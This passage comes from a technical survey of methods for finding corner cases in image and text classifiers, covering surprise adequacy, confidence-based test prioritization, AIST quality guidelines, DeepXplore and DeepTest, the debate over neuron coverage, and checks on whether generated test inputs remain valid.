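which stays above one half as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Within that distance, no attack of any kind can change the answer. In practice p is an estimate from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee comes with a small, stated chance of being wrong.

The guarantee requires the network to recognise noisy pictures, which lowers its accuracy. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ up to 0.15, and it classified 77.5% of noisy test pictures correctly, compared with 95% for an ordinary network on clean ones. Voting over many noisy copies of each picture should recover some of the difference. With σ = 0.15 and p = 99%, the guarantee covers changes up to an overall length of 0.35. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 numbers has a length of 1.74, about five times as much. More noise would extend the guarantee but lower the accuracy further.

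### Which images count as corner cases

Under the broadest reading of Ouyang and colleagues' definition, a picture is a corner case if some change within the bound ε makes the model wrong. For Crawford and colleagues' ordinary network, 33.5% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures are corner cases by this reading at a bound of 1/255, 96.3% at 3/255 and 99.3% at 8/255. Only 5.9% are wrong without any change. A set that includes nearly every picture does not help an engineer decide which to examine first, and its size depends mostly on the bound the engineer chooses. The definition is more selective for the adversarially trained network, for which 38.4% of the pictures are corner cases at 8/255.

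Ranking the pictures avoids the need for a bound. They can be ranked by margin, narrowest first, but an attack gives only an upper limit on the margin, since a nearer error may exist. The order will also partly reflect quirks of one trained network. Ford and colleagues' measurements suggest a substitute that needs less computation: increase the noise on each picture until 1% of its noisy copies fail, then rank the pictures by that noise level. Where the boundary is roughly flat, the two orders should largely agree. A thousand noisy copies produce about ten failures at that level, enough for a rough ranking.

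The other option is to rank by error rate under changes that the system will encounter in use, such as one-pixel shifts, neighbouring video frames or fog. The two rankings can differ: adversarial training widened the margins but made the results in fog worse. Ranking by margin is better mainly where someone may tamper with the input, for example by altering a road sign.

Realistic changes also cause errors on a different kind of image. When Kindermans and Staats allowed only changes that produced another plausible image for their task, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared. The remaining errors tended to lie near the true boundary between the classes and resembled the difficult images the network already misclassified in ordinary testing.

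## Handwritten digits: ranking a dataset by how unusual each input looks to the model

Ranking pictures by margin requires attacking each one or classifying many noisy copies of it. Another approach compares a picture's activations, the numbers that the units inside the network produce, with those of the training pictures. In a 2021 study at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), Ouyang and colleagues used this approach to look for corner cases among handwritten digits. They adapted surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced in 2019 to judge how thoroughly a test set exercises a network. It measures how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data.

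### Distances between activations

The engineer first chooses a layer of the network. If it has n units, the activation trace of an input x is the list of their activations:

α(x) = (a₁(x), a₂(x), …, aₙ(x))

Two pictures of a 7 can differ in many pixels and still have similar traces, if the network has learned to treat them alike. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) is a ratio of two distances between traces. The first distance runs from x to x_a, the closest training picture of the same class. The second runs from x_a to x_b, the closest training picture of any other class:

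DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(x_a)‖ / ‖α(x_a) − α(x_b)‖

A high score means that x is far from its own class compared with the gap between the classes in that region. If x has no label, its class has to be the one the model predicts. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) uses the predicted class in its formula.

Suppose x has the trace (2, 0) in a layer with two units, the nearest training picture of its class has (0, 0), and the nearest picture of another class has (4, 0). The score is 2/4, or 0.5. An input with the trace (−2, 0) also gets 0.5, although it is on the far side of its class and three times as far from the other class.

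### Three modifications

Ouyang and colleagues' first modification measures the second distance from x itself. The input at (2, 0), midway between the classes, now scores 2/2, or 1, and the one at (−2, 0) scores 2/6, or 0.33. The modified score is better at finding corner cases near the boundary but worse at finding atypical ones. For example, an input at (0, 100) is far from all the training data. Its original score is 100/4, or 25, but its modified score is just under 1, almost the same as for the input midway between the classes.

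The second modification deals with pairs of odd pictures that lie close together. If the training set contains one other strange picture of the same class at (1.9, 0), x has a neighbour only 0.1 away, and its score drops to 0.05. Ouyang and colleagues therefore replaced the nearest pictures with the centres of the two classes. If these centres are close to (0, 0) and (4, 0), the score is about 1 again.

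But the centre of a class is not always typical of it. People write a 7 with or without a crossbar, for example, and the two kinds might cluster around (0, 0) and (0, 10). The centre of the class would then be (0, 5), where there are no 7s. An ordinary 7 at (0, 0) would be 5 from its own centre and 4 from the other class's centre at (4, 0), so its score would be 5/4 = 1.25, higher than that of the input midway between the classes.

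The third modification uses local averages instead, for instance over the 20 training pictures of the class that are closest to x_a, and likewise for x_b. If one of the 20 is the strange picture at (1.9, 0) and the others are at (0, 0), their average is (0.095, 0), and x gets 1.905/2, or 0.95. (In the paper's formulas, the averaging is done on the pictures, and the network then processes the average picture. Averaging the traces, as here, gives a slightly different result.)

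### Results on digits and metal castings

Ouyang and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network on MNIST's 60,000 training digits. It misclassified 83 of the 10,000 test digits (99.17% accuracy). They also trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers to tell defective metal castings from sound ones, using 6,633 photographs. It misclassified 15 of 715 test photographs (97.90% accuracy).

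They plotted the share of errors scoring above every possible threshold, rather than fixing one threshold for counting a picture as a detected corner case, and reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct classification. Random scores would give 0.5.

| Score | Digits, last layer | Castings, first layer tested | Castings, last layer |
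|---|---|---|---|
| Original DSA | 0.976 | 0.757 | 0.799 |
| First modification | 0.983 | 0.752 | 0.800 |
| Second modification | 0.988 | 0.758 | 0.995 |
| Third modification | 0.997 | 0.944 | 0.991 |

The differences for the digits are larger than they look. On average, 239 correctly classified digits rank above each error with the original score, compared with about 34 with the third modification. For the castings, the second modification does slightly better in the last layer, but there are so few errors that moving one of them by 46 places would erase the difference. The third modification also did best when the researchers altered the digits with four kinds of adversarial attack, with AUCs from 0.923 to 0.992, compared with 0.839 to 0.959 for the original score.

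AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* (2022) applies the method to a fictional postcode reader. The network misread 100 of the 10,000 test digits. Among the 40 digits with the highest scores, the original DSA found 27 errors and its three modified versions found 32, 31 and 37. A random sample of 40 digits would contain an error less than half the time. Even the best ranking left the other 63 errors outside its top 40.

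The evaluation counts only errors as corner cases, so it treats a correctly read digit with a very narrow margin as a false alarm if its score is high. The results therefore can't show whether the method finds such digits. The data are also simple, since MNIST digits are small, centred and high in contrast, and the castings fall into only two classes.

Some of the highest-scoring digits were unreadable even to people. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, show a similar digit that could be either a 1 or a 4. Even the best possible model would sometimes misclassify it, and more training data would not help. More data would help with their other example, a 4 written as the Roman numeral IV, which is clear to a person but not to a model trained without Roman numerals. A list ranked by surprise can contain both kinds, and someone has to look at the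 images to separate them. For the postcode reader, AIST suggests declaring some ambiguous shapes unacceptable as input, such as a 9 with an open loop, which looks like a 4. Three of the 37 errors in the best list were 9s that the network classified as 4s.

*A Novel Statistical Measure for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Data Quality Assurance* (Ouyang, Echizen and Seo, 2023), a follow-up, concentrates on unfamiliar inputs. It takes its activations from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures and rebuild them, so the score doesn't depend on any particular classifier. The score separated digits from random noise perfectly and from CIFAR-10 photographs almost perfectly (AUC 0.996). The paper assumes that the highest-scoring digits are corner cases with a high risk of error. That may be true, but these results are weak evidence for it, because telling digits from photographs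 is much easier than telling which digits a classifier will misread.

### Cost, stability and plain confidence scores

DSA compares every test picture with the whole training set, which for MNIST means 600 million distances. Weiss and colleagues found that the original code took almost five minutes on a laptop. Their version took 13 seconds, and they could discard two-thirds of the training pictures with little loss.

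They also repeated part of the original 2019 evaluation on 100 copies of one network, each trained separately on MNIST. DSA's average AUC was 0.97 for distinguishing ordinary test digits from adversarial ones, and 0.84 for distinguishing them from digits with more realistic changes, such as altered contrast. Detecting an altered digit counted as a success even if the network still classified it correctly, so the test measures how well DSA detects unusual inputs rather than errors.

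Surprise adequacy also has a likelihood-based version, which estimates how densely the training traces are packed around x. Its AUC on the adversarial digits ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 across the 100 networks, which differed only because of randomness in training. DSA was more stable, but both versions depend on the choice of layer. In one 2019 example that Weiss and colleagues cite, using a different layer of the same model lowered the AUC from 0.99 to 0.82.

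A more serious objection is that a classifier already produces a measure of its own doubt. DeepGini, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses only the probabilities p₁ to p_C that the model gives to the C classes:

DeepGini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_C²)

This score is the chance that two labels drawn at random from those probabilities differ. A digit with 50% for "4" and 50% for "9" scores 0.5, and one with 98% and 2% scores 0.04. Related scores use only the highest probability, or the gap between the two highest.

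Ouyang and colleagues did not compare their scores with any of these. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did so for the original DSA in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*. They plotted the number of errors found against the number of pictures examined and divided the area under the curve by the area for a perfect ranking. On two MNIST networks, DSA scored 0.979 and 0.982, and DeepGini 0.983 and 0.985. On a CIFAR-10 network, DSA scored 0.943 and DeepGini 0.942. DSA thus ranks errors well, but no better than DeepGini, which needs neither the training data nor the activations. The third modification might do better, but this comparison did not include it. A 2022 replicability study, *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, had already reached much the same conclusion.

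Surprise scores did far worse in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 earlier methods. They scored between 49 and 62 on a scale where a random order gets 50. Li and colleagues also cite earlier studies to show that surprise and coverage measures don't correlate with finding faults, though one of those studies, judging by its title, is about neuron coverage (a measure of how many units a test set activates). Surprise scores may have done poorly in their test because they chose inputs that together covered the range of surprise values, instead of putting the most surprising inputs first. Such an order deliberately includes unsurprising inputs, so it finds errors slowly. Liu and colleagues' figures are a better guide to what a plain ranking by surprise can do.

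In Li and colleagues' test, the simple confidence scores had better average ranks than most of the newer, more elaborate methods. They work poorly when the model is confident but wrong, as in the earlier example, where a model classified a white trailer as "clear" with 98% confidence.

### Scoring ambiguity and atypicality separately

Li and colleagues' own method, DuFP, tries to catch such inputs too. It uses the activations of the network's second-to-last layer, scaled so that every trace z has length 1. For each class c, it finds the distance r_c(z) from z to the k-th nearest training input of that class, where k is a fixed share η of the class. A short distance means that the class is densely packed there, so the estimated density is

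f(z | c) = η / (V · r_c(z)^d)

where d is the number of units in the layer and V is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. Multiplying each density by the class's share of the training data, and scaling the results to add up to 1, gives the probability P(c | z) of each class. If ĉ is the class that the model predicts and c* is its strongest rival, the two scores are

ambiguity = P(c* | z) / P(ĉ | z)

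atypicality = 1 / f(z | ĉ)

When the two classes are equally large, the ambiguity simplifies to (r_ĉ / r_c*)^d, where r_ĉ is the distance to the predicted class and r_c* is the distance to the rival. Ouyang and colleagues' first modification uses a similar ratio, but it loses information that the atypicality restores. Suppose d = 2. An input that is 0.1 away from both classes has an ambiguity of 1. An input that is 0.8 away from its predicted class and 1.6 from the rival has an ambiguity of only 0.25, but its atypicality is 64 times as high as the first input's.

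DuFP takes the logarithm of each score, rescales both to run from 0 to 1 across the test set, and combines them:

total = (1 − λ) · ambiguity + λ · atypicality

Li and colleagues set λ to 0.2 for most datasets, which gives ambiguity more weight. Ranking was typically most accurate at an intermediate λ, and became less accurate when they used either score alone.

They tested DuFP on six datasets: clothing pictures, CIFAR-10, photographed house numbers, 100 classes from ImageNet, and two collections of texts. Each came in three versions, namely unaltered, corrupted (by blur or typing errors, for example), and half adversarial. That makes 18 settings. The measure was the average percentage of fault detection:

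APFD = 1 − (T₁ + … + T_M) / (N · M) + 1 / (2N)

where N is the number of inputs, M the number of errors, and T_i the position of the i-th error in the ranking. Multiplied by 100, it is about 50 for a random order. The best possible value depends on how common errors are: it is close to 100 when they are rare but only 75 when half the inputs are wrong.

DuFP came first in 14 settings and second in the other four. Its APFD averaged 5.9% higher than DeepGini's, but about two-thirds of that gain came from three settings, the adversarial versions of the clothing, CIFAR-10 and house-number pictures. In the other 15 settings, the average gain was 2.2%. On the house numbers, DuFP scored 90.9 against DeepGini's 88.7 without attacks, and 65.8 against 50.3 with them. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, it led by only half a point.

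DeepGini took less than a tenth of a second to rank any of the datasets. DuFP took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes, and one variant of DSA took almost ten hours on the house-number dataset. An engineer working with ordinary data loses little by starting with DeepGini. DuFP is worth the extra work when the inputs may have been tampered with and the training data are available. DuFP applies only to classifiers, because both of its scores require a predicted class.

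### Disagreement between stages of training

Liu and colleagues look for another sign of trouble, predictions for an input that kept changing during training. Developers often save copies of a network, called checkpoints, as it trains. If the final network gives a digit 90% for "4" and 10% for "9", and a checkpoint gave it 50% for each, the two sets of probabilities differ by 0.4 (half the sum of the absolute differences). The method averages this difference over 30 checkpoints. It then puts this average on a common scale with a second term and adds the two. The second term is larger when the final network's two highest probabilities are closer together.

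Liu and colleagues choose checkpoints using neural collapse, a pattern researchers have observed late in the training of many classifiers. The activations for each class bunch tightly around their average, and the averages spread out until every pair is separated by the same angle. Liu and colleagues use the weights of the final layer to measure how even these angles are at each checkpoint. They start with the final checkpoint and repeatedly add the one whose measurement differs most from those already chosen. This gives a varied set instead of only the checkpoints with the most even angles.

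The table shows the quality of the ranking on the scale described above, where 1 is perfect. The second column covers only the first 500 inputs.

| Score | Digits, whole ranking | Digits, first 500 | CIFAR-10, whole ranking | News topics, whole ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DSA | 0.982 | 0.685 | 0.943 | 0.838 |
| DeepGini | 0.985 | 0.720 | 0.942 | 0.862 |
| Checkpoint method | 0.986 | 0.739 | 0.952 | 0.879 |

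On digits, the methods have almost no room for improvement when scored over the whole ranking, but they differ more among the first 500 inputs. The checkpoint method's largest gain was on a text model that judged film reviews, where it scored 0.844 and DeepGini scored 0.725. On adversarial pictures, the checkpoint method came second on average to a method that learns from the whole course of training.

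Selecting checkpoints by their angles accounts for part of the gain. Averaged over all the datasets and networks, disagreement alone scored 0.885, disagreement across the selected checkpoints 0.903, and the full method 0.909. The main drawback is that the method needs checkpoints, which a company that buys a finished model seldom gets.

### From a ranked list to a representative set

A good ranking selects for difficulty, so its top inputs cannot be representative of what the system will meet in use. In AIST's best list of 40 digits, the error rate was over 92%, compared with 1% in the whole test set. The top inputs may also fail to represent every kind of failure. If a network misreads 300 open-looped 9s and five crossed 7s, and the 9s all score slightly higher, an engineer who examines the top 300 will miss the 7s.

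Liu and colleagues counted distinct failures by treating each combination of true and predicted class as one fault type. A 9 read as a 4 is one type, and a 4 read as a 9 is another, so ten digits allow 90 types. The 37 errors in AIST's list belong to 29 types. This repetition is modest, probably because the network makes so few errors.

Liu and colleagues ran a harder test on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, using a network that misclassified about a fifth of them. Among the 500 pictures ranked highest by each method, 5% of the total, their method exposed 374 fault types, slightly more than DeepGini's 360. Neither method is designed to select for variety.

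Methods that look for variety usually start with inputs that the model seems likely to misclassify and then remove near-duplicates. One way is to group the inputs by the activations they produce in the model and take the highest-scoring few from each group. Shen and colleagues' MCP (2020) groups them by the model's two most likely classes and selects evenly from all the groups. For example, inputs whose top two classes are 4 and 9 form one group, and those whose top two are 1 and 7 form another. SETS, another recent method, first discards the inputs that the model classifies with high confidence and then adds inputs one at a time, weighing both uncertainty and diversity.

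Selecting for variety can mean finding errors more slowly. On the digits in the table, SETS scored 0.444 for the first 500 inputs, well below DeepGini's 0.720. That may be worthwhile if the errors are more varied, but the score does not measure that, because ten copies of one failure count as ten successes.

Fault types are a rough measure because one type can have several causes. A network might read one 7 as a 1 because its top stroke is faint and another because the whole digit leans, and the two problems would need different training data. Grouping inputs by their activations could separate them, and slice discovery also looks for a trait that the members of a failing group share. Grouping the whole dataset can also help with the other sense of "representative". An engineer who labels a few randomly chosen pictures from every group, and weights each group's error rate by its share of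 the data, can estimate the overall error rate and also examine the rare groups.

### What AIST asks of a dataset

AIST's voluntary *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023) instead bases coverage on conditions listed before anyone has seen a failure. Developers name the attributes that matter, such as weather and time of day for a system that reads traffic lights, and define cases as combinations of their values. If there are only 10 to 20 combinations, they check that the training and test data contain all of them.

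For the postcode reader, AIST's reference guide lists four positions of the digit, three sizes, two levels of contrast, three tilts and three stroke widths, which makes 216 combinations. Four more features of a handwritten 9, with two values each, raise the number for that digit to 3,456. When there are too many combinations to test them all, software testers often use pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of values, such as "small" and "tilted left", to occur together at least once. Twelve well-chosen combinations achieve this for the first five attributes, because each one covers ten pairs.

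The coverage AIST expects depends on the risk. At the lowest level, developers define cases for the major risk factors and their combinations. At the second level, the most important risk factors should in principle meet the pairwise standard. At the third, developers set a standard that suits the use and the severity of the risk, which may mean covering every triple of values. The postcode reader would need the third level, because misdirected mail costs money. For the guideline's highest safety levels, AIST says only that developers should examine what further requirements to add.

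Every case also needs enough data, and AIST acknowledges that for rare events, such as thick fog in the earlier example, this can conflict with matching real frequencies. Where safety matters most, AIST's guideline allows developers to concentrate on the rare, risky cases, but AIST warns that this may reduce average performance.

Testing across different conditions does not necessarily expose the failures. When AIST divided the MNIST test digits into nine groups by size and stroke length, the network's accuracy was between 98.5% and 99.7% in every group, and several groups contained only one error. A test set balanced across these attributes would have been no better at exposing the misread digits than a random one, whereas 37 of the 40 digits with the highest surprise scores were misread. The surprise score only ranks pictures already in the dataset, so it can't reveal a condition that the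 dataset lacks.

The guideline mentions Ouyang and colleagues' method as a way to find unusual data, and lets developers decide case by case whether to remove that data as outliers or keep it as important rare cases. In the reference guide, the average distance to the decision boundary grew by 3.5% after engineers deleted the pictures of the highest-scoring castings from the training data and retrained the network. This is a small gain in robustness, but if some of the deleted pictures showed a rare kind of defect, the new network had less chance to learn it, and the average distance would not show this.

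## Generated road images: making new corner cases by transforming old ones

Ranking a dataset can only find corner cases that are already in it. If nobody has photographed a certain bend in fog, an engineer has to wait for fog or generate the image. Two systems from 2017 generate such images by applying ideas from software testing to neural networks. DeepXplore alters an input until several models give conflicting outputs. DeepTest adds effects such as rain and fog to road images and checks whether a network's steering angle changes. Neither system requires anyone to label the new images, and both use a measure called neuron coverage to guide the search.

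### DeepXplore: models that check one another

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, adapted differential testing, in which engineers run the same input through several programs that should behave alike and look for differences. Here the programs are neural networks trained for the same task. The search starts from an unlabelled picture, the seed, that all the networks assign to the same class c. The algorithm picks one network j at random and changes the picture x to increase

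(sum over the other networks k of F_k(x)[c]) − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

where F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c. The first term keeps the other networks at their original answer, and the second pushes network j away from it. In the third, f_n(x) is the output of a unit n that no earlier test has activated. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient of the whole expression with respect to the pixels and moves the picture a little way along it. Once the networks disagree, it stores the picture, records which units the picture activated and goes on to the next seed.

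Without restrictions, these steps would produce the faint noise typical of adversarial examples. Pei and colleagues therefore allowed only changes that might occur in a real camera's images. They could brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount, cover part of the view with a small rectangle, or add several tiny black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens. In one example, a network steered left round a bend in the original picture, but right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker.

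They tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets. The steering networks were versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2, trained on road images from a public challenge run by Udacity, an online-education company.

| Task | Disagreements found from 2,000 seeds, per network |
|---|---|
| Steering | 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,969, 1,976 and 1,996 |
| Handwritten digits | 827, 1,073 and 1,968 |
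| Detecting malicious PDFs | 789, 1,103 and 1,253 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 2,000 each |

When the networks disagree, at least one is probably wrong, but DeepXplore misses errors that they all make. If all three networks steer towards the guardrail, it reports nothing. This is a serious gap because separately trained networks often rely on the same fragile patterns. The method also fails when the networks are nearly identical. When two digit classifiers' training sets differed by a single picture, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

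### Neuron coverage and the argument for it

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that a set of tests activates. If T is the set of tests, N the set of units and t a chosen threshold, then

coverage(T) = |{ n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T }| / |N|

where out(n, x) is the activation of unit n for input x. (The formula printed in the paper requires every input to activate the unit, but the experiments count a unit once a single input has done so.)

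Pei and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network of eight units that tells cars from faces. A picture of a red car activates five of them, so coverage is 5/8, or 0.625. If a picture of a face activates four units, including two that the car picture did not, the two pictures together cover 7/8 of the network. A higher threshold makes units harder to activate. With t = 0.75, ten random photographs covered at most 1.5% of the units in any of the ImageNet networks.

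The argument for coverage starts from ordinary software, where a bug stays hidden if no test runs the line that contains it. Counting lines of code is useless for a neural network, because Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs ran all of them. They argued for counting active units instead, since each unit tends to learn its own rule, and a rule goes untested if no test activates its unit. In their example, a network that has seen red mainly on cars might mistake a clown's face for a car because the red nose activates an unusual combination of units.

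In measurements on digits, Pei and colleagues found that two pictures of the same digit shared 74 of about 84 active units on average, whereas pictures of different digits shared 46. Coverage therefore seems to track differences that matter to the network. In three further runs, they compared DeepXplore with and without the coverage term. The term raised coverage by only one or two percentage points, but it moved the altered digits 7% to 30% further from their seeds. It also reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They considered the larger changes worth the loss of some disagreements, because a tester can produce any number of failures by making tiny changes to a known one.

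Distance from the seed is a poor measure of variety, though, because a hundred pictures that all move a long way in the same direction score well but still resemble one another. The clown example also shows a weakness of coverage, which counts units one at a time. If a red car and an ordinary face have already activated the "red" and "nose" units, activating both in one picture does not increase coverage.

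### DeepTest: a rule in place of a label

DeepXplore requires at least two networks for the same task. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) needs only one, because it replaces the comparison between networks with a metamorphic relation, a rule for how an output should or should not change when the input changes in a known way. For example, adding rain to an image of a bend does not change the road's shape, so the steering angle should stay about the same.

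DeepTest applies nine transformations to road images. It adds a constant to every pixel to change the brightness, or multiplies every pixel by a constant to change the contrast. It also shifts, scales, shears, rotates or blurs the image, and imitates rain and fog with Photoshop filters.

An exact version of the relation would raise too many false alarms, because drivers can take the same bend safely at slightly different angles. Tian and colleagues therefore accepted an altered picture as handled correctly if

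(θ̂ − θ_t)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ is the angle the human driver chose in the original scene, which is also used as the label for the altered picture. θ_t is the network's angle for the altered picture, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered pictures. Angles run from −1 to 1, which represents 25 degrees in either direction. For a network with a mean squared error of 0.06 and λ = 5, the rule allows a deviation of up to √0.3, or 0.55, which is about 14 degrees, so it catches only large errors.

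The relation also fails if the transformation changes the right answer, as a 30-degree rotation may. For the seven transformations other than rain and fog, Tian and colleagues kept a setting only if the network's average error on the altered pictures stayed close to its error on the originals. This filter removes many unfair tests but can also hide a real weakness. If a network steered badly on nearly all blurred pictures, its average error would rise and the filter would discard blur as a test.

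They tried the method on Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, the networks that placed second, third and sixth in Udacity's challenge. The table gives the failures at λ = 5.

| Source of the failures | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven simple transformations | 152 | 129 | 49 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Combinations chosen by coverage | 89 | 65 | 666 |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 |

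The failures total 6,339. Tian and colleagues looked through them and judged 130, about 2%, to be false alarms. Rambo's 4,112 failures in fog make up 65% of the total and may well all come from one weakness. The totals also depend on the tolerance. Doubling λ to 10 cuts the failures in rain from 741 to 63, but those in fog only from 4,448 to 2,801, so the fog result is much less sensitive to the choice of λ.

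Only the last type of failure in the table, 13% of the total, came from a search guided by coverage. That search applies two random transformations to a picture and keeps the result if it activates a new unit. It then tries the successful transformations again on the new picture, and stops after a set number of failed attempts. Starting from 100 pictures, the search raised coverage of one part of Chauffeur from 46% to 88% with 254 new images, whereas 7,000 images with one transformation each reached 75%.

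Tian and colleagues also retrained Epoch on some of the pictures with artificial rain and fog. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on other foggy pictures and from 0.13 to 0.07 on other rainy ones. These test pictures had the same artificial effects as the new training pictures, so the improvement may not extend to real weather.

### The case against coverage

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) soon questioned whether high coverage makes a better test set. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, they argued that testers found failures because of how they searched, not because coverage was high. Coverage criteria divide a network's possible activations into many small regions. In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples throughout these regions, but very few natural inputs. A search that pushes pictures towards errors will therefore find many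 errors whether or not coverage is high. According to *NPC* (2022), they also showed that the criteria could not reliably distinguish between natural test sets of the same size with different error rates.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran a much larger experiment. They took two standard adversarial attacks and added a term that spreads activity more evenly over the units of a layer, which raises coverage. They produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks, including two versions of DAVE-2, by varying the weight of this term and other settings. They calculated how coverage correlated with the attacks' success rate, with how natural the pictures looked, and with how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes, obtaining 64 results for each.

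They tested whether coverage had a strong positive correlation, of at least 0.7, with each quality. It did in two results for the success rate, one for naturalness and three for the spread of answers. For the success rate, 33 of the 64 correlations were negative. One test on digits shows how raising coverage can distort a test set. They began with 30 correctly classified pictures of each digit and altered them to increase coverage by about 40%. Afterwards, the network classified 45% of the pictures as "8", a digit that tends to activate many units anyway, so making pictures look like an 8 to the network was an easy way to raise coverage.

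Harel-Canada and colleagues also ran the public code for DeepXplore and DeepTest, and found that many road scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering labels. DeepTest's ranges allow adding 100 to every pixel and then multiplying by 3, which raises even a black pixel to 300, above the maximum of 255.

The experiment is weakened by altering each picture for two competing goals, higher coverage and a successful attack. Giving the coverage term more weight would probably make the attack less successful even if coverage were a good sign of a thorough test. The average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest weight. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using coverage as a target than against using it to describe an existing test set. Harel-Canada and colleagues wrote that they "do not claim that NC [neuron coverage] is useless" and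 warned only against naive attempts to maximize it.

A test set can also reach 100% coverage without trying everything the network can do. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes corner cases that turned up after a test set had already reached full coverage.

Defenders of coverage have mostly tried to improve the measure. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which drops the threshold and measures how widely the units' activations vary and how they vary together. In their experiments, it outperformed the older criteria. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, object that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a unit activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more inputs with activations of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues ignore any input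 that lowers the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests, and Kim and colleagues found differences of up to 10.42%. They also dispute the evidence for NLC, because it assumes that a more diverse test set must have higher coverage.

The older, thresholded measure, by contrast, never falls as tests are added, and it has a known maximum. An engineer can reasonably treat low coverage as a hint that a test set is narrow, but high coverage is only weak evidence that the set represents every kind of failure.

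### When the generated picture is no longer a fair test

A completely white road image is an obvious mistake, but subtler ones are harder to count. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, therefore recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site to judge the output of five tools. The study counted an image as valid if a person could confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid image can still be a bad test if the tool has changed its correct label. For example, if a generator turns a 5 into a clear 1 and the network answers "1", the tool wrongly records an error because the expected label is still "5".

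The study used digits, house numbers and ImageNet photographs, but no road images, and every test began as a 5 or a pizza. Riccio and Tonella modified DeepXplore so that it looked for errors in a single network. Two people judged each picture, and only pictures on which they agreed counted. Combining the results for validity and for labels gives the share of reported failures that were real:

| Tool | What it changes | Digits | House numbers | Photographs |
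|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Brightness or patches of pixels | 74% | 60% | 85% |
| DLFuzz | Faint noise on the pixels | 99% | 48% | 95% |
| Sinvad | The compressed code from which a generative model draws the picture | 58% | 8% | 50% |
| Feature Perturbations | The early layers of a generative model | 53% | 37% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | The curves of a digit stored as a line drawing | 93% | 5% | not tested |

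Each tool produced only 20 photographs, so those percentages are rough. People recognised 90% of Sinvad's pictures as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. A generative model keeps its pictures close to realistic as it changes them, and the most direct way to make the network stop classifying a picture as a 5 may be to replace the 5 with something else.

Software can do some of the checking. Riccio and Tonella tested two programs that reject a picture if an autoencoder trained on the original data cannot rebuild it well. The programs agreed with people 78% of the time on average. People accepted 81% of DeepXplore's pictures as digits, but the two programs agreed with them only 11% and 16% of the time, mainly because DeepXplore had altered the black background that every training digit shared. These programs measure how unfamiliar a picture is, so they tend to reject unusual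 but valid corner cases along with meaningless pictures.

### Diffusion models and driving world models

Newer generators produce much more convincing pictures. Diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise step by step, can redraw a sunny street as a snowy one instead of laying a filter over it. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) found that diffusion models preserved labels better than older generative models on complex pictures, with a best rate of 92.86%. The rate varied even within ImageNet, where more than 86% of the altered pizza pictures still showed pizzas, but nearly half of the teddy bear pictures no longer showed teddy bears.

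An edited road image can keep its original label only if the road stays the same, which DeepTest's steering rule assumes. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024), people compared images before and after editing and judged whether the road still had the same shape and turned the same way. An automatic validator wrongly accepted 3% of the edited images and wrongly discarded 18% of the valid ones. The wrongly accepted images can cause false alarms. Losing valid images matters less if the losses are random, and more if the validator tends to reject the unusual scenes that testers most want.

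Realism must be checked separately from the label, because a cartoon of a road can keep the bend but look nothing like a camera image. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) has people rate realism from 0 to 1, separately from whether the original label still applies, and counts how often they are unsure about the label. Automatic methods take less effort, and the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes checks that score how similar in meaning a new input is to its seed.

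A single picture also can't show whether a wrong steering angle leads to a crash. Recent work therefore tests the planner, which chooses the car's path, in generated scenes that respond to the car. Some of these scenes come from world models, which predict how a scene will continue after each action. *CrashDojo* (2026), for example, uses world models based on accidents to test planners.

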